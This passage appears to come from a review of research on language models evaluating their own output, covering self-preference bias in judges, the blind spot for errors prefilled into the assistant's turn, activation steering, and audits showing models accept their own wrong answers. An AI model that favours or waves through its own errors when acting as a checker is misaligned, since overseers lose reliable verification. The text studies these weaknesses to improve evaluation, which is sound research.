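Roytburg and colleagues repeated the step-by-step condition with their control and described the results as inconsistent. On MATH-500, reasoning raised the excess from -2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5 14B and from 9.4 to 18.9 for Qwen2.5 7B. On MMLU, the excess fell for all five judges. Four of them voted for their own wrong answers more often when they reasoned first, but their votes for other models' wrong answers increased by more. Across the three datasets, the excess fell in 11 of 15 comparisons, but small changes are hard to interpret because the two conditions had different numbers of test cases.

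The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues measured how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer, and reasoning can lower that rate by making the judge more accurate overall. The excess is a narrower measure, which can rise while overall accuracy improves or fall while it gets worse. The rate at which a judge votes for its own wrong answer matters more to a designer who wants fewer undetected errors. Chen and colleagues' results with long reasoning are encouraging for that purpose, and Roytburg and colleagues did not test long-reasoning models.

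### Preference within a model family

If familiarity causes self-preference, a judge should also favour text by other models in its family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For 194 open-ended prompts, a judge from each family compared responses from every pair of families, with each pair shown in both orders. No judge saw its own output, so any extra preference for its family's responses could not come from having written them.

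Awuni and colleagues looked for family preference by comparing the support that each family's responses received from different judges. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others can confuse preference with response quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen responses 62% of the available votes and the other families an average of 46%, but the Qwen responses were the strongest in the set, and the other judges also favored them. By the same comparison, Yi, the weakest family, appeared to have no bias.

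| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| **Qwen** | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| **Yi** | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| **Gemma** | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |

The lifts are positive for all four families. They persisted when Awuni and colleagues controlled for length, style and estimated quality, and when the researchers added the verdicts of two human annotators on a subset of the pairs. The lifts may be diluted, because the analysis counted a case as a tie if the judge picked a different winner when the two responses swapped places, which happened in 55.4% of cases.

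Awuni and colleagues also recorded how probable each response was to each judge. Same-family responses had an average perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for other responses. Adding this difference to the statistical model reduced the coefficient for family membership by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, so most of the apparent effect of family was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability causes the effect, since similar training could make same-family text both more predictable to the judge and more likely to be preferred. Testing whether predictability is the cause would require an experiment that varies it while keeping quality fixed.

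They cite *Self-preference bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, as earlier evidence that judges favour text with low perplexity, and Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) for same-family preference when judges grade against a list of criteria. Recognition alone can't easily explain family preference, unless judges mistake text from related models for their own. The hard-question explanation doesn't easily account for it either, because general confusion gives a judge no reason to favour one family. The familiarity explanation predicts it directly. However, the study used open-ended prompts without an answer key, so it can't show whether familiarity leads judges to accept wrong answers.

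### Newer models

Most of these judges date from 2024 or earlier. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each response out of 10, and pairs within a quarter of a point counted as equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues measured how often each judge chose its own response in such pairs, then subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons that did not involve its responses. To avoid mistaking random choices for fairness, they included only judges that picked the better response at least 80% of the time when the difference was large.

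More capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more. The method uses two language models to decide which responses are equally good, and three human experts agreed with its classification of pairs 79.8% of the time on cases chosen to be difficult. A preference between equally good responses also does not directly reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues therefore provide better evidence that strong models favor responses in their own style than that they miss their own errors.

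A model's preference for its own work over better work would be more serious, especially on tasks where people still outperform models. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes such tasks, which range from graphic design to planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

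If one of these models preferred its own output to better work by an employee, any of the three explanations could apply. The employee's work would have a different author and probably less familiar wording, and the model might fail to recognize its strengths for the same reason that it could not produce them. Roytburg and colleagues' control would help here too. If the model also preferred another model's weaker output to the employee's work, self-authorship could not fully explain the preference.

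## How the place of an error in the conversation changes the verdict

The controls in the previous section changed who wrote a wrong answer. Other experiments keep the wrong answer identical and change only where it appears in the conversation. If the model corrects the error in one place but not in the other, the difficulty of the error cannot explain the difference.

A language model receives a chat as one text. The program that runs the chat adds special markers to show where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the user or the assistant (the model). Developers train chat models on this format, so after a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model will probably write a reply. These markers are the model's only record of who wrote what. An experimenter can therefore put a sentence into the assistant's turn, a technique called prefilling, and have the model continue as if it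 had written the sentence itself.

### Self-Correction Bench

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) applied this technique to three sets of errors. SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as a sum that is off by one. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 solutions to grade-school math problems, each with one mistake, inserted by GPT-4.1, that leads to a wrong result. PRM800K-SC has 448 solutions to competition problems, containing mistakes that a language model actually made.

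In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the inserted answer is 3. The model ended its turn without comment when the answer was in that turn, but replied that the answer is 2 when the same words were in the user's message.

Let $P_{\text{model}}$ be the share of cases in which the model still reaches the correct final answer when the error is in its own turn, and $P_{\text{user}}$ the share when the error is in the user's message. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

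$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{model}}}{P_{\text{user}}},$$

or zero if $P_{\text{user}}$ is zero. On GSM8K-SC, Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 65.2% of the errors in the user's message and 1.9% of those in its own turn, which gives a blind spot of 97%. This is almost the opposite of a shared blind spot, where the model lacks the knowledge to find the error anywhere. The ratio can also make a modest gap look large. On PRM800K-SC, the same model's rates were 18.1% and 2.0%, a gap of 16 points that counts as a blind spot of 89%.

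The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that answered without a long reasoning trace, including four Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode off. The table shows how often, on average, these models reached the correct answer. The middle column shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error.

| Errors | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, then "Wait" | In the user's message |
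|---|---|---|---|
| **SCLI5** | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| **GSM8K-SC** | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| **PRM800K-SC** | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The averages combine models with very different results. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the trivial errors in its own turn, while Qwen3 14B, with reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%.

The two conditions differ in more than apparent authorship. After writing "The answer is 3" in its own turn, a model can stop, which counts as a failure even though nobody asked it to check the answer. If the error is in a user's message instead, the model has to start a new turn and respond. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the turn's position, and makes claims only about conversational role, not authorship.

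In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) removed part of this difficulty by telling the model in every condition to audit its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result. They left the error in the model's reasoning and added an identical copy in a message from the user, a tool or the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these copies made the model significantly more likely to reject the error explicitly. For Qwen2.5 72B on arithmetic, the rate rose from 16.7% to 70.0% with the copy in memory. A copy inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 percentage points, so repetition alone does not explain the increase. Putting the copy in plain tags with no assigned role raised the rate to 40.0%, so part of the increase came from presenting the claim as a separate item.

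The final answers, however, barely changed. The models often recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one, so the copy mainly affected whether they rejected the error explicitly. That matters if a program acts on the verdict, but much less if it uses only the final answer. Each combination had just 30 problems, and Chen and colleagues had selected problems on which the model initially failed to correct the inserted error.

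### Corrections missing from the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training data. The replies used to train chat models are usually polished, so they seldom contain a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several collections. In five ordinary collections, the median example had none of these words, and at least 95% of examples had no more than one. In two collections of traces from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Some of the difference is because reasoning traces are much longer, but the ordinary collections would still give a model few corrections to learn from.

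Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. The word keeps the turn from ending, and in ordinary text it often comes before the writer reconsiders something. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3 32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases, averaged over the three sets. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and turning on the reasoning mode, which uses the same weights, raised it to 89.4%. The model must therefore have already been able to correct most of these errors.

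Every text in this test contained an error, though. In the terms used earlier for refinement loops, the results concern $r$, the share of wrong answers repaired, but not $b$, the share of correct answers broken. A program that added "Wait" to every answer would need a high $r$ and a low $b$.

To test whether training data explains the blind spot, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%, although over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics. On GSM8K-SC, recovery from errors in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while recovery from errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. The blind spot is calculated from the ratio of these two rates, so the fall in the second rate also reduced it. Had that rate stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot on that set would have fallen from 97% to 44%, instead of the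 reported 35%.

Reasoning models, whose training contains many more corrections, had a small or negative blind spot. The 64.5% average therefore doesn't describe current reasoning models well. It may still apply when a program turns reasoning off to save time.

### Steering the model's internal state

As a model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, its activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's turn ($h_{\text{model}}$) and once with it in the user's message ($h_{\text{user}}$). The average difference over $N$ errors is

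$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h_{\text{model}}^{(i)} - h_{\text{user}}^{(i)}\bigr).$$

Tsui subtracted a multiple of $d$ from the activations at one layer while the model processed an error in its own turn. This moved the activations towards those for a user's message without changing the text. Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 1.9% of the errors in GSM8K-SC without this change, and from 25.8% when Tsui subtracted three times $d$. Changing the activations by the same amount in a random direction had no effect, and adding $d$ reduced recovery to zero.

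The direction $d$ came from GSM8K-SC but also helped Llama on the other two sets, so it does not depend on one kind of problem. At five times $d$, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant turn before correcting the error, as if its own text had been a message from the user. At that strength, it still recovered from only 31.4% of the GSM8K-SC errors, less than half the rate for errors in the user's message. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along $d$, so it must work mostly in some other way. Tsui ran these steering tests on only two models, both with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

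### What happens with a model's own errors

The inserted errors show that a model may fail to use knowledge it has. Tsui also tested how many of their own mistakes models could correct when those mistakes appeared in a user's message. These mistakes, called on-policy errors, came from two public collections.

The blind-spot formula is uninformative here because the models had left all these errors uncorrected. $P_{\text{model}}$ is therefore zero by definition, and the formula gives 100% if a model catches even one error in the user's message. Tsui instead reports only $P_{\text{user}}$, which ranged from 4.3% to 10.8% depending on the model and the collection.

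The next table compares the models' performance on their own mistakes with their performance on another model's mistakes, with the error in the user's message in both cases. The models' own mistakes are from ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions, and the last column leaves out ProcessBench's two olympiad-level parts.

| Model | Another model's errors (PRM800K-SC) | Own errors (ProcessBench) | Own errors, easier problems |
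|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2 7B** | 65.8% | 6.1% | 10.5% |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 57.6% | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 18.1% | 9.9% | 12.4% |

If a model like these left 1,000 of its real errors uncorrected, moving them into the user's message would lead to a correct answer in roughly 43 to 108 cases, so the 64.5% figure is not the share of real errors a model could recover. The formula behind it compares how the model handles errors in two positions, using errors it can often correct in at least one of them. A model's own mistakes come disproportionately from problems it cannot solve, unlike a mistake that someone inserts into a problem such as 1 + 1.

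This selection also means that the table does not prove that the effect depends on the errors being the model's own. Qwen2.5 7B's own errors all come from problems it failed, but the other model's errors include many on problems Qwen would have solved. A fair comparison would use other models' wrong answers to the problems Qwen failed.

A model may also be able to distinguish inserted text from its own writing. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, identified 9–35% of inserted passages that went against its preferences, and identified none of its own text as inserted.

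Errors that the models missed even in the user's message are harder to interpret. In some cases the model may have lacked the necessary fact or skill. In others it may have been able to find the mistake but accepted the user's working without checking it, or attempted too short a calculation. Tsui therefore treats 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch.

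The same figure may be too high as a measure of how much the change of position helps. Some of these answers might have been correct on any second attempt, and the test did not include a comparison in which the model solves the problem again. The 4.3% also represents only about six corrections out of 138 errors, and all three models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had a model write patches for real software problems and rate their correctness, then ran tests to see which patches worked. Given pairs of one working and one failing patch, the model scored the working patch higher in about 99% of pairs when it rated them in a fresh context, 92% when the patch was in one of its earlier turns, and 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply.

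### Telling the model who wrote the text

The position of a text might matter because it implies who wrote it. If so, telling the model that it wrote the text should have a similar effect. Khullar and colleagues tested this by putting insecure patches in the user's message. The prompt said that the model had written the patch, said that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average harm ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a 10-point scale. The ratings changed much more when the model assessed a patch it had written earlier in the conversation.

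Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so that writing style could not reveal which model had chosen a set. Each model then rated sets of similar quality, some its own and some another model's. Whichever model had chosen a set, the prompt labeled it "your own selection" in some runs and the work of "another language model" in others.

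The "own" label raised ratings by an average of 0.43 points on a 7-point scale, whoever had actually chosen the set. The true source had no significant effect on ratings. Compared with unlabelled ratings, six of the ten judges scored sets higher under the "own" label and lower under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 scored sets higher under the "own" label but not lower under the "other" label, while GPT-5.5 scored them lower under the "other" label but not higher under the "own" label.

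The effects are closer in size than the two conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a scale from 1 to 7, while half a point is 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label raised overall ratings by only 0.196 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or about 2% of the range, and lowered ratings for feasibility. Khullar and colleagues could have found an effect of that size and still described the ratings as close together, because they were comparing the effect of labels with the larger effect of position. Chae and colleagues were testing whether labels had any effect.

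The tasks also differ. People can reasonably disagree about which story elements go well together, so a label has more room to sway that rating than it does with a plain security flaw. The results are therefore compatible, and suggest that naming an author has a small effect that varies with the task. Consistent with this, *Section 4b*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that attributing a transcript to Claude changed ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and by more for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

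Chae and colleagues did not test tasks with verifiable answers, but an earlier experiment did. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models for the latitudes of cities and then let them change their answers, usually after advice said to come from another model. Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed that answer and 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid it. The displayed answer was in the model's own turn, and the prompt also called it the model's original answer, so the label, the position and simply seeing an answer may each have contributed to the difference.

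## Shared blind spots: why a model accepts its own wrong answers

In Tsui's experiments, three small models rarely corrected their own earlier mistakes, even when those mistakes appeared in a user's message, so the error's place in the conversation can't explain those failures. A simpler explanation is that a model often repeats the mistake while checking and then finds that its result matches the candidate.

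### Checking by solving again

Some answers are easier to check than to find. A model can test a proposed root by substituting it into the equation. But to check whether a scan shows fluid around the left lung, it has to look for fluid in the scan, which is also how it reached its answer. If it misreads the scan the same way twice, it will accept its wrong answer.

This can happen even if the evaluator has no idea who wrote the candidate. Suppose it solves the problem afresh and accepts the candidate only if the two answers match. Let $q(a)$ be the chance that it reaches answer $a$, let $q'(a)$ be the same chance for another model, and let $W$ be the set of wrong answers. The evaluator then accepts wrong answers at these rates:

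$$\text{own: } \frac{\sum_{a\in W} q(a)^2}{\sum_{a\in W} q(a)} \qquad\qquad \text{other model's: } \frac{\sum_{a\in W} q'(a)\,q(a)}{\sum_{a\in W} q'(a)}$$

Suppose a model checks a candidate answer by solving the question again and accepts the candidate if the two answers match. On one question, it gives the right answer, A, 10% of the time, the wrong answer B 80% of the time and the wrong answer C 10% of the time. It then accepts 72% of its own wrong answers. If another model answers A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, the first model accepts only a third of that model's wrong answers. It accepts the right answer just 10% of the time, whichever model gives it, so the check does harm on this question. If the first model instead spread its errors evenly over nine wrong answers, it would accept only 10% of them. Solving again therefore catches fewer of a model's errors when the model tends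 to repeat the same one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) applied this matching rule literally, using one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family, because it counted shared wrong answers as correct. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

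Models that judge in the ordinary way follow the rule less strictly. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) sorted verdicts by whether the judge and the answering model had each solved the question. It found that the mix of right and wrong answers under evaluation influenced the outcome more than the judge's own ability to answer. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much of real self-evaluation amounts to solving the question again.

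### The VeriMap audit

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether models are especially likely to accept their own errors. Their audit, VeriMap, covers six open-weight vision-language models and five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a fresh context, with no indication of who had written them. A separate text-only model graded the answers against reference answers, and a human expert agreed with it in 98 of 100 sampled cases.

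On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers and about 81% of their correct ones. The second figure is calculated from the balanced accuracy that Jin and colleagues report for each model. Acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only about 1.15.

To separate leniency from own-error dependence, the researchers had all six models judge the wrong answers of all six. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers to 4,646 questions. They then fitted a statistical model in which the log-odds that evaluator $j$ accepts a wrong answer from generator $g$ on dataset $d$ are

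$$\alpha_j + \beta_g + \gamma_d + \delta_j\,[j=g] + u.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the evaluator's general leniency, $\beta_g$ is how convincing the generator's errors are to evaluators in general, and $\gamma_d$ adjusts for the dataset. The bracket equals 1 if the evaluator and generator are the same model and 0 otherwise. The last term, $u$, includes an effect for each question-evaluator pair, so an evaluator may be more lenient on questions that are hard for it. After these adjustments, $\delta_j$ measures own-error dependence, and $e^{\delta_j}$ is the corresponding odds ratio.

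| Model | Accepts own correct answers | Accepts own wrong answers | Odds ratio for own errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phi-4-Multimodal** | 64% | 46% | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) |
| **Qwen3-VL-8B** | 70% | 56% | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) |
| **Lingshu-7B** | 80% | 67% | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) |
| **MedGemma-1.5-4B** | 83% | 77% | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) |
| **Gemma-4-E4B** | 93% | 87% | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) |
| **HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B** | 97% | 92% | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) |

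All six odds ratios are well above 1. If an evaluator accepts another model's wrong answers half the time, a ratio of 2.32 means it accepts its own wrong answers 70% of the time, and a ratio of 8.53 means 90%.

These odds ratios can make the effect seem larger than it is in practice. MedGemma had the highest ratio, but in a second sample with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, it accepted its own wrong answers only 13 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. The average over the six models was 17.6 points. This is partly because the ratio describes a single question with the other terms held fixed, and on many questions an evaluator accepts almost every answer or almost none, regardless of which model wrote it.

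Jin and colleagues also used the second sample to test whether the models simply favour their own answers, right or wrong. The models accepted their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct answers, a gap 7.1 points smaller than the one for wrong answers. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that general self-preference doesn't fully explain why models accept their own wrong answers. The evidence is weak, because the difference between the two gaps was 26 points for Gemma but averaged only about 3 for the other five models, and no single model's result was significant after correction for multiple tests.

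If a model prefers its own correct answers to other models' correct answers, that doesn't show that it recognises its own work. A model that evaluates answers by solving the problem again would have the same preference, because it can often solve the questions it answered correctly, but would reach a different answer on many of the questions that other models answered correctly.

### Answering again without seeing the candidate

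Jin and colleagues next had the same model retry questions it had answered wrong, without showing it the original answer, so that answer can't have steered the new one. Of the new answers, 79.0% repeated the original error or were compatible with it. In a stricter rescoring of 1,503 wrong answers, 8.3% of the new answers were correct, 75.7% repeated the error or were compatible with it, and 16.0% were wrong in another way or unclear.

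The repeat rate depends partly on how the program samples. If it always takes the most probable token, the same prompt will produce the same answer again, even if the model assigned that answer only a slightly higher probability than the right one. Jin and colleagues used the original prompt with no randomness in at least one of their comparisons. The 79% is therefore weaker evidence of fixed misconceptions than it seems, but re-solving the problem still won't catch a repeated error, whatever its cause.

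Other results in the study show that these evaluators did more than solve the problem again. When the only check was whether a new solution gave the same answer as the candidate, the models accepted about 90% of wrong answers. The ordinary check accepted fewer wrong answers and separated right from wrong slightly better.

Sometimes Phi-4 was merely agreeing with the answer it was shown. For 255 answers that Phi-4 had accepted, the researchers gave it a competing answer to judge, which it had produced without seeing the first. It accepted both in 187 cases. In 68 of the 255 pairs, one answer was yes and the other no, and Phi-4 accepted both in 63 of those. A model that worked out its own answer and compared it with the one shown would hardly ever accept both. Phi-4 apparently accepts most answers that seem plausible to it, and its own answers usually seem plausible to it even when they are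 wrong.

The verdicts also did not depend much on the image. When Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar other image of the same kind, the model still accepted 66.4% of the answers it had wrongly accepted and 70.4% of those it had correctly accepted. A similar scan may show the same finding, so some of these verdicts were still right. But the result is also consistent with a different blind spot, in which the model answers from what is typical for such a question and then judges the answer by the same standard.

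### Five rounds of feedback

In the last part of the audit, the generator received the evaluator's verdict and explanation and answered again, for up to five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67–96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had passed the evaluator's check. Only 1.5–5.9% ended up correct. In a comparison covering 6,000 runs, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

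About 88% of the initially wrong runs in that comparison received at least one false acceptance. With five independent chances of 71% each, the figure would be 99.8%, so the verdicts evidently tended to repeat from round to round. The template for later rounds may also have contributed to the loss of accuracy, because it asked for "a corrected answer", which could push a model into changing an answer that was already right.

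The 71% figure is not a reliable estimate for other settings. Most of the six models have 4 to 8 billion parameters, and medical images are unusually hard for them. In a sample of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. The prompt also required the verdict before the explanation, whereas current reasoning models usually work through a problem before they judge. Own-error dependence is more likely to generalise than the false acceptance rate, since it appeared in every model and the mechanism doesn't require images. But the audit did not test it on text, on everyday pictures or in large models.

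### How this fits with the control for difficulty

Roytburg and colleagues found that controlling for difficulty removed an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. This seems to contradict the audit, but much of the conflict comes from how the results are calculated. Roytburg and colleagues start with all of a judge's votes for its own worse answers and subtract its votes for other models' worse answers, whereas an odds ratio compares the two rates directly.

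For Qwen2.5 72B on MMLU, those rates were 62.0% and 42.7%. The control removes 69% of the votes, yet the odds of a vote are still 2.2 times as high for Qwen's own wrong answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the control removes 64% of the votes and the odds ratio is 2.6. Both odds ratios are near the bottom of the VeriMap range. If the six medical models accept 71% of their own wrong answers, 17.6 points more than they accept of other models' wrong answers, the control would remove about three quarters of those acceptances.

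The results still disagree somewhat after the conversion. Only about half of the results from Roytburg and colleagues show a significant excess, whereas all six models in the audit do. The experiments used different models and tasks, but the form of the test probably matters too.

In the pairwise comparisons that Roytburg and colleagues used, a model that couldn't produce the correct answer may still recognise it when shown it. In an accept/reject test, the model sees only the wrong answer, which has to be plausible but doesn't have to be better than an alternative. Self-evaluation in a refinement loop works the same way, so the audit matches it more closely. Tree search with a vote prompt is more like the pairwise test.

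The measured excess also depends on which substitute answers the control uses. In the earlier example, the model usually answers B when the right answer is A. If it picks at random whenever its new answer matches neither option, it chooses B over A 85% of the time. When the control replaces B with C, the model chooses C 50% of the time, so the excess is 35 points. If the substitute answer comes from a model that also answered B, the excess is zero. A control whose wrong answers match the model's own therefore subtracts the shared blind spot along with the difficulty of the question.

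Roytburg and colleagues' main control accepted any wrong substitute, so it mixed the two cases. In their stricter comparison, where the wrong answers matched, eight of the eleven judges showed no positive excess, as the re-solving explanation predicts. The other three showed an excess that a shared answer can't explain. They were Qwen2.5 32B, with an excess of 11.8 points, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, both discussed above.

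Shared answers may not explain the rest. Across the eleven judges, the average excess was close to zero under both the stricter and the looser control. If matching answers had been the main source of the excess, the stricter control should have lowered it.

Jin and colleagues' statistical model accounts for how hard a question is, but not for which wrong answer a generator gave. An evaluator that reached the same wrong answer again would produce their odds ratios, and so would one that favoured its own phrasing. They acknowledge that the result does not identify the mechanism. Repeating the audit with only the wrong answers that two models share would help distinguish these explanations. An odds ratio near 1 would point to a shared blind spot, and one that stayed high would point to style or authorship.

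### Checks by the same model, the same family and other families

Lu and colleagues studied a wider range of model sizes and tasks, testing 37 text models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense and factual knowledge. Unlike the medical evaluators, these models reasoned step by step before each verdict. Most of the analysis concerns 21 post-trained models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families.

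Verifier gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from other model families. Models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. They were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

The comparison between self-checks and cross-family checks is confounded because the generators also differ. A strong model that checks itself evaluates only a strong model's errors, which are mostly on hard problems, while its cross-family average includes much weaker generators. If an evaluator accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones regardless of the generator, the gain is about 7 points with a generator that is right 90% of the time and 26 points with one that is right half the time. The rise in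 false acceptance is stronger evidence than the fall in gain, but it too may partly reflect harder problems.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether models are worse at checking solutions from models similar to themselves. They converted each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and measured how closely two models' embeddings pointed in the same direction on the same problems. The twelve models formed 24 pairs within families and 108 across families. In both groups, the more similar the evaluator was to the generator, the more wrong answers it accepted. Across families, the gain from checking also fell as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a strong pattern.

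A second measure of similarity, the probability that the evaluator assigned to the generator's text, showed the same pattern. The researchers first subtracted each generator's average, because some models write text to which every model assigns high probability. These results are still correlations, and the paired models differ in ability as well as style. A strong evaluator and a weak generator will produce dissimilar solutions, and the evaluator will catch many errors simply because it is better at the task.

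Reasoning training made self-checks less useful. Lu and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families with versions that had undergone further training, including reinforcement learning on reasoning. The trained models solved many more problems but gained less from checking their own answers. In these self-checks, they rejected fewer correct answers but accepted more wrong ones. They gained more than the base models from checking other families' answers, especially for Qwen3.

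One explanation is that the training strengthened a bias towards familiar reasoning. Another, which Lu and colleagues suggest, is that the trained models already check their work while solving a problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

This could raise false acceptance without any change in the evaluator. In the earlier example of slips and misconceptions, the evaluator accepted half of the wrong answers on its first pass and about 90% of those on its second. If a reasoning model makes the first pass inside its own trace, an experimenter who measures only the later check will see the 90% false acceptance rate.

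The phrase search detects only words associated with checking, so it counts a recheck that confirms an error the same as one that fixes it. Even so, this explanation fits the pattern well. It accounts for a model that checks itself poorly but checks other families better than before, and it doesn't require a bias toward familiar text. The two explanations are also compatible, since a model that has removed its slips is left with the errors it can't see. Both have the same implication for whether to add another self-check, but only the bias would be a defect in the evaluator.

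### Errors that recur in every sample

Re-solving is least able to catch an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how common such errors are. It takes a model's most probable answer to a question and draws 15 more at random, then counts a self-consistent error if the first answer is wrong and all 15 others match it in meaning. This test picks out errors that the model makes nearly every time, since an answer that appears 95% of the time passes in 46% of cases, and one that appears 80% of the time passes in only 4%.

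In tests of nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer errors in which the wrong answer varied between samples. The number of self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of all errors as models improve. The models date from 2024, so the trend may not extend to current ones.

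A common way to detect errors is to sample several answers to the same question and trust them less if they disagree. Tan and colleagues compared this method with direct self-evaluation, in which the model judges its own answer and the probability it assigns to the word "True" is taken as its confidence. Each score below is the chance, on the science questions, that a method ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

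| Model | Disagreement, varying errors | Disagreement, self-consistent errors | Self-evaluation, varying errors | Self-evaluation, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| **Qwen2.5 14B** | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| **Mistral 12B** | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Disagreement between a model's answers could not detect self-consistent errors, because these are by definition errors on which the answers agree. An evaluator that only solved the problem again would also score about 0.5 or less. The actual self-evaluation scores were somewhat higher, ranging from 0.68 to 0.75 on the trivia questions, so a model's judgement of an answer can contain some sign of doubt even when the model always gives that same wrong answer. The sign was too weak to rely on, particularly for Qwen2.5 14B on science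 questions.

Many of these errors were specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. This figure comes from a single pair of models, and the Llama model was much larger.

Different models can share confident errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined ratings that one automated judge had got wrong with high confidence. Three language models gave the same wrong rating in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected if their errors were independent. Rating scales have few options, so models are more likely to agree on them than on trivia answers. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the human ratings used as the answer key.

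### Models that agree with themselves

A designer might still prefer a model whose generator and evaluator roles agree, since an evaluator with different standards would reject good work at random. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) examined whether such agreement is a sign of reliability. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and myocardial infarction. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. In another, it gives an example of a concept and later judges whether the example is valid.

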